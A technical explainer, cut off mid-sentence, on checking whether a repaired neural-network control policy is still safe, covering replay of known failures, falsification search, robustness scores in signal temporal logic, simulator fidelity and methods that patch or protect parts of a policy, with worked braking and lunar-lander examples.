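# Checking that a repaired learned policy is safe: repeated search, regression tests and proof

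## What has to be checked after a policy is repaired

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Developers train it by adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) until the policy's actions score well in simulation or match good examples. Researchers have trained such policies to brake cars, dock spacecraft and play video games, mostly in simulation. When a policy breaks a safety requirement, developers often repair it instead of training a new one from scratch. They then need to check whether the known failures are gone and whether the repair has caused new ones.

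### The basic terms

Suppose a learned policy controls the brakes of a car that is closing on a slower car ahead. Ten times a second, the policy receives the gap and the closing speed and sets the braking force. Engineers call a policy that controls a physical system a controller. A scenario is one choice of starting state and any disturbances. For example, one scenario might have a gap of 30 metres, a closing speed of 20 metres per second and a dry road. In a simulated run, the policy picks a braking force and a computer model calculates the gap and closing speed a tenth of a second later. These steps repeat until the danger has passed or the cars have touched. The search space is the set of all scenarios that a test may try.

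Testers need to check whole runs because a wrong action can cause harm much later. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a car-following task where this can happen. Full braking can prevent a collision only while the gap exceeds v²/2a, where v is the closing speed and a is the strongest possible braking. For a car closing at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the limit is 25 metres. If the car starts 30 metres away and its policy waits half a second before braking, only 20 metres remain, so a collision is certain even though the cars have not yet touched.

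A safety requirement is a precise condition that every run must satisfy, for example that the gap never falls below 2 metres. Robustness measures how much room a run had to spare. In this example, it is the smallest gap during the run minus 2. A run whose smallest gap was 5 metres has a robustness of 3, and one whose smallest gap was 1.5 metres has a robustness of −0.5. A negative value means the run violated the requirement, and zero counts as a pass.

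A counterexample is a scenario in which the policy violates the requirement, such as the 30-metre start with the late braking. A repair is any change to the policy meant to remove known counterexamples. The developers of the late-braking policy might train it further on that scenario, with full braking as the correct answer. Kresse and colleagues retrained controllers this way in their car-following task, as a baseline for their own method. They mixed in 100,000 ordinary safe steps to keep the rest of the behaviour the same.

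### Why a repaired policy is a new policy

The trouble with further training is that a network has no separate compartment for each scenario. The same weights produce every action. A toy policy with made-up numbers is enough to show the effect. Let s be the closing speed and g the gap, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let the braking command be

command = s − g + 0.2.

At a speed of 0.9 and a gap of 0.6, the braking command is 0.5. Suppose the car needs 0.7 to stop in time. Retraining raises the weight on speed from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the constant from 0.2 to −0.05. The command in this scenario rises to 0.7, so the car now stops in time. At a speed of 0.5, where most of the training runs lie, the command is unchanged for every gap, so ordinary driving looks the same. But retraining also unintentionally weakens braking when a slow car is close behind another. At a speed of 0.2 and a gap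 of 0.1, the command falls from 0.3 to 0.15.

Real networks have thousands of weights or far more, so the side effects of a repair are harder to trace. In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) give the example of a care robot that reaches its patient in time from everywhere except the kitchen. After a repair, it also reaches the patient in time from the kitchen, but it now drives unsafely in the patient's bedroom. They add that even a small change to the weights can break behaviour that was correct.

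In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how much training changes the behaviour of agents learning to play Atari games. A single update changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of all states. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median guess was 1,000. The rate dropped sharply when a linear model replaced the deep network, so depth seems to be a large part of the cause. These agents were still in training and were not being repaired. Much of the change was also harmless, since about 5% of preferred actions still flipped at each update late in training, when the scores had stopped moving.

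Kresse and colleagues found that their retraining baseline altered the output in about 97% of states for one type of network and about 48% for another, counting any change above one millionth. On a command scale from −1 to 1, the average change was about 0.32 for the first type and 0.04 for the second. After repeated rounds of retraining and checking, both sets of retrained controllers passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that the requirement holds for every scenario in a set. A repair can therefore change the output in nearly every state and still produce a safe policy, but developers cannot rely on tests of the old policy to show that the repaired one is safe.

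Repairing a policy can introduce new failures. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) divided the starting states of a simulated underwater vehicle into 2,000 small regions and used a verifier to prove which were safe. They then repaired the policy with a method that did not try to preserve what already worked. The repair cleared the observed failures from 730 of 896 failing regions, but 9 of the 141 regions proved safe lost their proof. In a second task, in which a car must climb out of a valley, 29 of 366 proved regions lost theirs. A lost proof is weaker evidence than a crash, because the verifier was sound but incomplete, meaning that its proofs are always right but it may fail to prove a safe policy safe. Still, the repairs removed the safety guarantee for those regions. On public roads, Waymo's driverless cars began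 to pull away too early from stopped school buses only after a release that changed how the software predicts other road users, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator.

Some repairs leave the shared weights unchanged. Kresse and colleagues propose overriding the policy's action only inside selected small cells of the state space. A result from before the repair then still holds for any run that never enters an altered cell. But a run that starts far from those cells can enter one later, so somebody still has to check which earlier results hold.

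### Four possible outcomes

Each scenario in the search space can pass or fail under the old policy and under the new one, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Old policy | New policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | fixed |
| fails | fails | remaining failure |
| passes | fails | new failure, or regression |
| passes | passes | preserved success |

Lu and colleagues base their definition of a good repair on this division. They ask for a policy that fixes as many failing scenarios as possible, on the condition that every scenario that passed before still passes. A solution always exists, since the old policy meets the condition, although it fixes nothing. Meeting the condition can mean fixing fewer failures. In the valley task, the version of their method that protected proved regions lost none of them, but it cleared 123 failing regions, while the unprotected version cleared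 189.

The obvious test of a repair is to replay the known failures. Replay takes little effort and developers should always do it, but it can reach only the top two rows of the table, fixed failures and remaining failures, because the old policy failed on every scenario in the file. A new failure is a scenario that the old policy passed, so it cannot be in a file of old failures. Replay also covers only the failures that somebody recorded, and others may remain between them.

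A lower failure count after a repair does not show that the repair introduced no new failures. In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) trained fresh policies only on the counterexamples, or failures, found in earlier ones. The fresh policies failed in ways the originals had not. In a task with a two-legged walking robot, the search found about 41 failures in the original policy and 145 in the fresh one. In a pole-balancing task, the count fell from about 174 to 52, but these totals don't show whether the original policy also had all 52 of those failures.

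### A braking example with invented numbers

Later sections return to the following example, whose numbers are invented. It concerns a braking controller whose scenarios differ only in the initial gap and the closing speed. Both are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the search space is a square with an area of 1, and each point in it is one scenario.

The old policy fails in a region that covers 4% of the square search space, and its developers have recorded twenty failures there. Their repair fixes the whole region but creates a new failing region elsewhere, a square about 0.03 on each side that covers 0.1% of the search space. By area, 4% of scenarios are fixed, none are remaining failures, 0.1% are new failures and 95.9% are preserved successes.

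The developers do not know any of these percentages. They replay their twenty recorded failures, and all twenty now pass. The repair is a large improvement, since it shrank the failing area by a factor of forty. But all twenty would also have passed if the new failing patch had covered 10% of the square, which would have made the policy worse than before.

### Three claims that are easily confused

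After such a replay, someone is likely to call the repaired policy safe. The word can stand for three different claims.

How much a result of "no failure was found" means depends on which scenarios the search tried and on its budget, the number of simulated runs it was allowed. Replaying twenty past failures is a very narrow search. Falsification is a harder test that searches for a counterexample by driving robustness down. A single counterexample shows that the policy can fail, but not how often. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, a 2024 paper on estimating failure rates, points out that such searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the search space unexplored.

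"Failures are rare" is a claim about probability, so it needs a stated distribution of scenarios. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines the failure probability as the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when a run violates the requirement and 0 otherwise. The repaired policy fails on average once in 1,000 runs if every point of the braking square is equally likely, but once in ten if a tenth of real traffic falls inside the new patch.

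The claim that no failure exists covers every scenario in the search space, including those no one has simulated. Establishing this claim requires a proof unless there are few enough scenarios to run them all, and the proof holds only for the model of the car and the road on which it is based.

In the braking example, the replay found no failure, and failures are rare if all scenarios are equally likely, but failures do exist.

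Published work does not always keep the claims separate. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) counts a system as safe if a finite exploration finds no failure, or if the estimated failure probability stays below a threshold. A policy can meet either standard without meeting the other. The paper does state that falsification gives no formal proof.

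If a policy passes every test run but a verifier cannot certify it, the policy could still be either safe or unsafe. Kresse and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a car steering around obstacles, and none was unsafe. Their verifier still could not certify the car as safe and flagged a possible violation after three time steps. The 1,000 runs may have missed a rare failure, or the verifier may have flagged a violation that cannot happen, because it works with sets of states somewhat larger than those the car can reach.

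### The order of work

The checks build on each other. Testers first write down the requirement and the search space, before they see any results from the new policy, so that nobody can adjust either one to suit the results. They then estimate how much the repair has changed the policy's behaviour outside the scenarios it was meant to fix. Next, they replay scenarios where the old policy succeeded and scenarios where it failed. They do this early because replay takes little computation, and if an old failure remains, the policy goes straight back for more work.

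A fresh search is worth running only on a policy that passes the replay. The search can use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next scenario, or an adversary trained specifically against the new policy. If the search finds no counterexample, the testers work out what they can conclude, which depends on whether the scenarios were sampled at random or chosen by a guided search. If it finds one, the developers repair the policy again and the checks start over, because the result is a new policy. This repeats until a stopping rule is met. If the system is small enough, formal verification can then prove that no counterexample exists in part or all of the search space. The last steps are deciding whether to release the policy and monitoring it in use, where it meets scenarios that the search space may have left out.

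## Stating the requirement and the search space before the retest

Testers may change the written standard in good faith after seeing the results, for example by deciding that a failed scenario was unrealistic. The failure still becomes a pass, even though the policy has not improved. To prevent this, testers should settle six things before the first run, including the random seeds, which are the numbers a simulator or search algorithm uses to generate its random choices. The table applies all six to the braking controller, again with invented numbers.

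| What to fix | Braking example | How a later choice lets a bad repair pass |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The gap never falls below 2 metres | A limit of 1.5 metres passes a run whose smallest gap was 1.7 metres |
| Time horizon | 10 seconds | A run cut off after 4 seconds passes even if the cars would touch after 5 |
| Scenario parameters and bounds | Gap and closing speed, each from 0 to 1 | If the new failing patch lies at gaps of 0.10 to 0.13, a lower bound of 0.15 removes it |
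| Simulator version | One named version and its settings | A version with stronger brakes hides late braking |
| Random seeds | A list of 20 seeds | Testers can repeat a search with new seeds until one search finds nothing |
| Budget | 1,500 runs | A search stopped after 300 runs misses a failure it would have reached at run 400 |

Whether a falsification tool finds a violation can depend heavily on its random seed and simulation budget, as results from a yearly competition show. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe a task in which a simulated car must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. Each tool had ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations. ForeSee found a violation in eight trials and missed it in the other two. At least four of the eight successful trials took more than 380 simulations, so they would have found nothing under the competition's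 2021 budget of 300.

The written standard can contain mistakes. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers began to rerun the reported violations in an independent checker that year and found that one team had copied a requirement wrongly. The maximum brake input was 325 in earlier reports but 350 in a file that the teams shared. The checker had inherited wrong time bounds for another requirement and at first rejected correct results. Testers who find such a mistake during a retest can correct it, but they then need to run both the old and new policies under the corrected standard.

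Different bounds can also make two results for the same task impossible to compare. In the pole-balancing task, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta required the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre and shifted its starting position by at most 0.05. In *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) required it to stay within 1 unit and allowed shifts of up to 2. If those shifts apply to the starting position, a cart that starts at 1.5 breaks the requirement before its controller has acted. Testers should remove scenarios that no policy could pass, or count them separately, because they provide no evidence about the repair.

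### Turning a requirement into a number

Engineers often write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time. It combines comparisons such as "gap ≥ 2" with "and", "or" and "not", and with time operators such as "always" and "eventually". The time operators each apply over a time window, so the braking requirement becomes "always, from 0 to 10 seconds, gap ≥ 2".

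Every comparison has a margin, here the gap minus 2. A few rules combine the margins into the robustness of the whole requirement, written ρ:

- ρ(not A) = −ρ(A)
- ρ(A and B) = the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
- ρ(A or B) = the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
- ρ(always A) = the smallest value of ρ(A) in the time window
- ρ(eventually A) = the largest value of ρ(A) in the time window

For the braking requirement, the "always" rule gives the same robustness as before, the smallest gap minus 2, so a good margin at one moment cannot make up for a violation at another.

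The time windows also determine how long each run must last. One competition requirement concerns a line of five cars. At every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars must reach 15 at some point in the next 30 seconds. Checking it takes 100 seconds of simulation, because the last window opens at 70 seconds and closes at 100.

The rule for "and" can misdirect a search when the margins have different units. Suppose a car must stay below a speed of 120 and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. At a speed of 110 and 4,700 revolutions, the margins are 10 and 50. The speed has the smaller margin, although the engine is much closer to its limit in relative terms. A search that tries to lower the robustness would therefore concentrate on the speed. Dividing each margin by its limit gives about 0.08 for the speed and 0.01 for the engine, so the engine now has the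 smaller margin. The division doesn't change the sign of either margin.

*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem with joint requirements. If one part is easy to violate, a search tends to keep reporting violations of that part and overlook the rest. After a repair, for example, a remaining failure in a car's heading could hide a new failure in its lane position. Recording the robustness of each part separately makes it easier to notice when a search has overlooked one.

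### A faulty formula for a lunar lander

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta explain their search method with a simulated lunar lander. Its height runs from 0 to 10 and its tilt from −1 to 0. Whenever the height is below 5, the tilt must be at least −0.5. Put another way, the height must be at least 5 or the tilt must be at least −0.5. By the rule for "or", the robustness at any moment is

max(height − 5, tilt + 0.5).

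This is negative only if both terms are negative, meaning the lander is both low and tilted too far. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta instead add the two terms and treat a negative sum as a violation.

| Height | Tilt | True verdict | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | violation | −4.3 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | safe | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.5 | −0.6 | violation | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The top row is the paper's example, and the sum classifies it correctly. In the middle row the lander is upright, so it is safe at any height, but the sum is still −3.5 because the height term of −4 outweighs the tilt term of 0.5. The sum is also far lower for this safe state than for the real violation in the bottom row, so a search that minimises it could waste runs on upright landings.

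The sum is negative for every violation, since two negative numbers add up to a negative number. But it also gives false alarms, because it is negative for half of all combinations of height and tilt, and only a quarter of all combinations are violations.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta say they normalise the variables in such cases but give no formula. Suppose they rescale height and tilt to run from 0 to 1, which puts both limits at 0.5. At height 1 and tilt 0, the sum becomes −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, which is correct. At the same height and a tilt of −0.2, it becomes −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, which is a false alarm because that tilt is allowed. Half of all combinations still give a negative sum. Other scales would not remove the fault, because when a lander is close to the ground and only just within its tilt limit, the tilt term is close to zero and the negative height term makes the sum negative.

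Their lander experiment used different requirements, so the example does not show that their published failure counts are wrong. One of the lander requirements also has an error as printed. Close to the ground, the lander's angle must be "> −1 ∨ angle < 1", where ∨ means "or". Every angle meets that condition, and its robustness, max(angle + 1, 1 − angle), never falls below 1. The intended word was probably "and", which would make the robustness negative whenever the lander tilts by more than 1 in either direction. A tester who copied the printed rule would never find a tilt failure. Calculating the robustness by hand for a few obviously safe and obviously unsafe states would expose both errors.

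### When the same scenario can pass and fail

Many simulators add random sensor noise, wind or traffic, so the same scenario can pass in one run and fail in the next. One solution is to make the seed part of the scenario. In *SimFusion*, a study of driving simulators, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) use a seed from 0 to 99 to set how the surrounding traffic behaves. A scenario with a fixed seed should give the same result every time, but a pass covers only that seed. In the *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta explain that their search keeps regions it has already explored unless the seed is fixed, because the same parameters could fail again under another seed.

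Testers can also let the random seed vary and use repeated runs to estimate each scenario's chance of failure. Three failures in 20 runs give an estimate of 15%. A single pass is weak evidence, because a scenario that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing even five runs in a row. The requirement then has to state what chance of failure is acceptable. Average robustness is a poor substitute because it can hide failures. For example, nine runs at 1 and one failed run at −2 average 0.7.

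Testing the old and new policies on the same seeds makes it less likely that a difference between them is due to luck. Testers should also add seeds that the developers did not use during the repair, because the new policy may work only on the seeds used in the repair.

A simulator can give different results even with a fixed seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processing among the causes of variation. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), an earlier study found that a third of the scenarios run in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, could give inconsistent results. Before the retest, testers can run the old policy several times on the same scenarios and seeds. If any verdict changes, they should treat the simulator as random.

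### What the simulator can and cannot show

A search can find only failures that its simulator can produce. In one task from Sorokin and colleagues, a car must brake for a pedestrian who crosses the road. Their simpler simulator gives the driving software the exact position of every obstacle and uses a basic model of the car's motion. CARLA, their more accurate simulator, produces laser-scanner readings that the software has to interpret. A failure to detect the pedestrian can therefore appear in CARLA but not in the simpler simulator. CARLA still leaves out anything about real pedestrians that nobody has modelled.

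A failure that appears only in the fast simulator is a false alarm, and the search wastes effort on it. Sorokin and colleagues consider it worse when a search in the fast simulator misses a failure that the accurate one would show. They ran a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict where the results would agree. Their search used the fast simulator only where the classifier predicted agreement with high confidence. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the accurate simulator as a search that used only that simulator, with 31% fewer accurate runs. Choosing the simulator at random did not bring the same gains. After a repair, testers would need to check the classifier again, because the new policy may steer the car into situations where the simulators disagree.

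Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation also mixes cheap and accurate simulators, but it predicts robustness instead of agreement. Shahrooei and colleagues begin with random runs in each simulator, most of them in the cheap one. They then fit a statistical model that links the two:

accurate robustness = η × cheap robustness + gap.

Here η is a constant estimated from the runs, and the gap is a correction that varies from scenario to scenario. For any untested scenario, the model predicts the robustness and gives a measure of uncertainty. At each step, the search estimates how much a run would reveal about where the lowest robustness lies and divides that by the computation the run requires. It picks the scenario and simulator with the highest result, then updates the model. The search may therefore choose a run that reveals less if it requires much less computation.

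*Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) reports their first experiments, in which they simply assumed that an accurate run uses five times the resources of a less accurate one. They made the less accurate simulator by adding sensor noise or rounding values to two decimal places. In three simulated control tasks, with 25 to 35 search steps and 15 seeds, the method cut the number of accurate runs by 10% to 24%.

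The table shows results for searches that mixed two simulators, an accurate one and a faster one. A counterexample is confirmed if the policy also fails on it in the accurate simulator, and the saving is the reduction in computing effort relative to a search that used only that simulator. The 2024 study ran 200 search steps on each of five tasks. It measured effort by multiplying the ratio of the simulators' running times by a score for how similar their runs were, so the figures are not pure computing time. In the lander task, only the accurate simulator included wind and turbulence.

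| Task | Cost of an accurate run, in cheap runs | Share of runs in the accurate simulator | Saving per confirmed counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 4.5 | 27% | 65% |
| Highway driving | 14.5 | 11% | 26% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 13% | 70% |

The table leaves out pole balancing and motorway merging, because the savings reported for them conflict with the paper's own explanation.

Mixing simulators took less computation, but with the same number of search steps, searching only the accurate simulator found more confirmed counterexamples in every task except the lunar lander. Mixing therefore makes most sense when there isn't enough computation to run every search step in the accurate simulator. The study checked whether failures found in the less accurate simulators were real, but not how many real failures those simulators had missed. Its accurate simulators were modified versions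 of simple test environments, so "confirmed" does not mean that anyone saw the failure in a physical system.

Testers who use more than one simulator should decide in advance which one's results are final, and rerun every counterexample there before sending the policy back to developers. Otherwise developers may change a working policy to fix a failure that occurs only in the low-fidelity simulator.

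## Judging how far a repair may have changed other behaviour

Before running the new policy, testers can ask how the developers repaired it. Different types of repair change a policy in different places, so the answer helps testers decide where to look for new failures.

| Type of repair | Where actions can change | Where new failures can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the original data plus corrected failures | In any state | Anywhere, especially in states that are rare in the data |
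| Fine-tuning on the corrected failures alone | In any state | Anywhere, including ordinary driving |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the old policy | In any state, but less where the penalty applies | Mainly in states that the penalty leaves out |
| A patch for chosen inputs | Only in and just around the patch | In any run that enters the patch, even long after it leaves |

### Retraining and fine-tuning

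Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights. If the only training data are the corrected failures, nothing in the training preserves the rest of the behaviour. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, compared fine-tuning with retraining on a network that classifies handwritten digits, and both methods corrected all 50 misclassified digits. Fine-tuning on those digits alone cut accuracy on the test images from 98.0% to 67.0%, while retraining with the original data raised it to 98.7%. Part of that rise comes from the repair itself, because the 50 digits were taken from the test images. Fine-tuning also used a learning rate ten times as high, so the missing data may not explain the whole gap.

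The damage can be much harder to see. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AeroRSI*, repaired a policy that flies a simulated drone to a target described in words. They went back to states shortly before a failure, tried other actions, and kept an action only if, in two consecutive tries, the policy flew on from it without failing. They trained one version of the policy on 837 of these repairs mixed with 1,990 states from successful flights, where it had to keep its existing actions. They trained another version on the repairs alone.

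The version trained on both repairs and ordinary states reached the target on 57.6% of 3,005 test routes, and the version trained only on repairs reached it on 57.5%. But the repairs-only version collided on 32.0% of routes, compared with 29.5% for the other, a difference of about 76 routes. It also turned in 19.6% of its actions, compared with 15.8%. Turns made up 30% of the repairs, so the policy seems to have learned to turn more often during the rest of the flight too. A route-by-route test suggests that the extra collisions are not due to chance differences between flights, though it does not cover differences between training runs. Both versions still collided less often than the original policy, which collided on 38.6% of routes.

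### Penalising departures from the old policy

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) pair a learned policy with a backup controller in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*. The backup uses a model of the system to look several steps ahead and overrides the policy if the next action would leave no safe way to continue. In what they call naive repair, they run the two together, train the policy on the resulting safe runs and repeat until the backup no longer intervenes.

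Their alternative starts from those safe runs and adjusts them to reduce

½ × the sum of (new action − old action)²

over every step, while keeping each run safe. The policy then trains on the adjusted runs. The process repeats until the sum stops falling. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta also try to limit the change, by using a sub-policy trained on the failures to correct the original.

Zhou and colleagues tested both repairs on Mountain Car, the valley-climbing task. They required the car to reach the top at a speed of at most 0.02, which the original policy exceeded. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average, the naively repaired policy took 89.3, and the repaired policy that stayed close to the original took 84.9.

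They also derive an upper limit on how much the backup's interventions can reduce performance. Because they cap the cost of each step at 1, the loss can grow no faster than in proportion to the number of steps, H. But their limit includes a term that grows with H², and they wrongly take this to mean that the loss can grow that fast. With 100 steps and a 5% chance of three or more interventions, that term alone is about 248, while the total cost of a run is at most 101.

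A driving experiment in the CARLA simulator gives better evidence of side effects. A policy was trained to keep to its lane at 8 metres per second, and then a frictionless patch, like ice, was added to a roundabout. The original policy skidded out of its lane and did not return, while both repaired policies recovered. When the ice was removed, the naively repaired policy still steered inwards where the skid used to happen and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary, but the other repaired policy stayed in its lane.

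Replaying the icy scenario would not have exposed this problem, because both repaired policies pass it. Whether the crossing is a new failure depends on the requirement. The written rule gave a car that left its lane 5 seconds to return, so this run may have passed, though it would have failed a rule that the car must never leave its lane.

### Patches for chosen inputs

REASSURE, Fu and Li's method, keeps the old network and adds a small patch network to its output. It works on networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its inputs into many regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. REASSURE finds the region that contains a failing input and calculates the smallest linear correction that makes every output there acceptable. The patch also includes a support network, whose output is 1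 inside the region and drops steeply to 0 outside it, which switches the correction off.

Fu and Li prove that if the drop is steep enough, the output stays the same in every region that does not touch the patched one. Neighbouring regions that met the requirement still meet it.

The correction must work at every corner of the patched region, but the one printed in the paper's worked example does not. The example network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must stay between 0 and 2. In the faulty region, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). The printed correction, −½x₁ − ½x₂, lowers that to 2, but at the corner (0.2, 0.4) it lowers the output from 0 to −0.3, which is below the allowed range. A correction of 0.25 − 1.25x₁ works at all four corners. The optimisation described in the paper does cover every corner, so the mistake is only in the example.

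Fu and Li also tested a network that advises pilots on avoiding other aircraft. It gave wrong advice in 87 regions where another aircraft approached from the left. REASSURE corrected all 87 and broke none of the 79 correct regions they checked, where the other aircraft approached from the right. A rival method that changes the weights of one layer also corrected all 87. Changing the last hidden layer broke 66% of the 79 regions. Changing the first hidden layer broke none of them, but it reduced accuracy on the training data from 97.9% to 85.6%, which a check of the 79 regions alone would have missed.

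For large networks, REASSURE can patch an intermediate layer, which needs less computation. The patch then affects every input that produces similar values in that layer, and such inputs can look very different. Fu and Li acknowledge that the change is then no longer guaranteed to be local in the input space.

### How a local patch can have distant effects

Fu and Li's guarantee covers the network's output for one input at a time. A controller's output also determines its next input, so a single changed action can lead to states that the old policy never visited.

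Suppose a patch makes the braking controller brake fully, at 8 metres per second squared, whenever the gap is between 15 and 23 metres. A car that used to pass the test enters this range at a closing speed of 12 metres per second. Under the old policy, it braked gently, left the range at 10 metres per second, and then braked hard enough to stop in time. With the patch, it leaves the range at 4 metres per second. No earlier run had such a low closing speed at a gap of 15 metres, and the unpatched part of the network happens to release the brakes there. If they stay off, the cars collide less than four seconds later, outside the range the patch covers, even though the patch worked as intended.

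Wu and colleagues measured a similar effect, although their repair changed weights throughout the network. On 2,125 training routes where the drone failed both before and after the first round of repair, the two failures were a median of 40 metres apart. When an earlier policy flew the same routes twice, the median was 13 metres, though that figure comes from only 56 routes. In a replay, all 2,125 routes would count as remaining failures, but on many of them the drone now fails somewhere else. A flight ends at its first failure, so repairing that failure can also expose another further along the route.

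They also went back to 1,048 states with an accepted repair and repeated the action that the original policy had taken before it failed. The flight passed their check 27% of the time when the original policy flew on from there, and 57% to 67% of the time when policies from later rounds did. Whether an action is safe therefore depends on the policy that takes over next, and a label from an earlier round may no longer be right. ReachECO, the repair method of Kresse and colleagues, accounts for this by working out the future behaviour that a local change would cause.

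### Protecting regions that already work

Developers can also build protection for old successes into the repair. Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair, the 2023 method of Lu and colleagues, does this in seven steps:

1. Divide the starting states into small regions and run a verifier on each.
2. Simulate 100 random starts from every region. Each region is now proven safe, failing (at least one of its runs fails) or unproven with no failure found. Protect the proven regions.
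3. Choose the failing region with the highest average robustness, which is probably the easiest to repair, and make small random changes to the weights.
4. Score the changed policy by its average robustness on the failing starts in that region, plus the average logarithm of its robustness on all protected starts.
5. Reject the change if any protected start now fails. Otherwise, accept it if the score rises, and occasionally even if the score falls, so that the search does not get stuck.
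6. After 100 attempts, simulate the failing regions again. Protect any that no longer fail, and return to step 3.
7. When progress stops, run the verifier on every region again.

The logarithm in step 4 acts as a barrier, making the score fall faster and faster as a protected run approaches failure. The logarithm is about 0.7 for a robustness of 2, −2.3 for 0.1 and −6.9 for 0.001. Runs that fail get a fixed low value such as −1,000. But the score averages over all protected starts. With 141 protected regions there are 14,100 starts, so one failure would lower the score by only about 0.07, which a modest improvement in the region under repair could outweigh. The barrier discourages dangerous changes, but only the rejection rule in step 5 stops the search from letting a protected start fail in exchange for a gain elsewhere.

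Even that rule covers only the sampled starts, so the final verification is necessary. Running the verifier after every change would take too long. In Mountain Car, it took about 33 minutes per region, or roughly 20 days of processor time for one pass over all 900 regions.

Lu and colleagues compared this method with the unprotected repair described earlier, which uses the same random search. In one task, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. In their version of Mountain Car, the car had to reach the top within 110 seconds, at any speed.

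| Task and repair | Proven | Unproven, no failure found | Failing | Failing regions fixed | Proofs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, before repair | 141 | 963 | 896 | – | – |
| Unprotected repair | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 730 | 9 |
| Protected repair | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 730 | 0 |
| Mountain Car, before repair | 366 | 11 | 523 | – | – |
| Unprotected repair | 485 | 52 | 363 | 189 | 29 |
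| Protected repair | 469 | 21 | 410 | 123 | 0 |

A third method, which followed the gradient of the score and rejected any change that broke a protected start, fixed nothing in either task.

In the underwater task, protection did not reduce the number of regions fixed. Of the 896 regions that failed before repair, each repair fixed 730. The other 166 were the only regions that failed afterwards, so neither repair created a failing region. The nine regions that lost their proofs therefore showed no failures in simulation. The protected repair added only 32 proven regions, so most of its 730 fixes are supported only by 100 simulated runs each.

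In Mountain Car, the protected repair fixed fewer failing regions but also caused fewer new failures. The unprotected repair fixed 189 of the 523 failing regions, which should have left 334, but 363 failed afterwards, so 29 were new. At most 11 of those 29 could have been unproven regions, so at least 18 had been proven safe before the repair.

The protected repair also caused new failures, leaving 410 failing regions instead of the expected 400. None of the ten new ones had been proven safe, so they must have come from the 11 unproven regions, which the method had left unprotected. Lu and colleagues write in their introduction that the repair will not introduce new errors, but their results support this only for the proven regions. In the underwater task, 963 of the 2,000 regions were also unprotected, and it was luck that none of them began to fail. Developers could add the sampled starts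 from such regions to the rejection rule, but this would take more simulation and might mean fixing fewer failures.

A new failure in a region that operators trust can do more harm than an old one that they know to avoid, because people who use a system learn where they can rely on it. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who are used to one diagnostic model and may misdiagnose patients when an updated model makes unfamiliar mistakes. The unprotected repair of Mountain Car was better by number of failing regions, but that number doesn't measure this kind of harm.

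You and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared 16 repair methods on image classifiers.

| What the method changes | Number of methods | Failures fixed | Test images newly misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model, through new or reweighted training | 6 | 14.8% | 1.94% |
| Selected neurons | 8 | 7.3% | 1.72% |
| Selected layers | 2 | 6.0% | 0.94% |

These averages are only a rough guide, because many methods did not work on all five networks. REASSURE, one of the two layer methods, caused new misclassifications on 0.14% of handwritten digits. A low rate of new failures can also mean a method does very little. GenMuNN, which mutates the weights of suspicious neurons, caused almost no new failures but fixed nothing on four of the five networks.

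### Measuring the distance between two policies

The size of the change in a network's weights is a poor measure of how much a repair changed other behaviour. Fu and Li tested a method that looks for the smallest change to the output layer's weights. They used it to remove 25 watermarks, which are images with deliberately chosen labels that let an owner recognise a copied network. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96.8% to 6.7%. REASSURE removed the same watermarks without any loss of accuracy.

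Comparing actions is more informative. For N states, the average distance is

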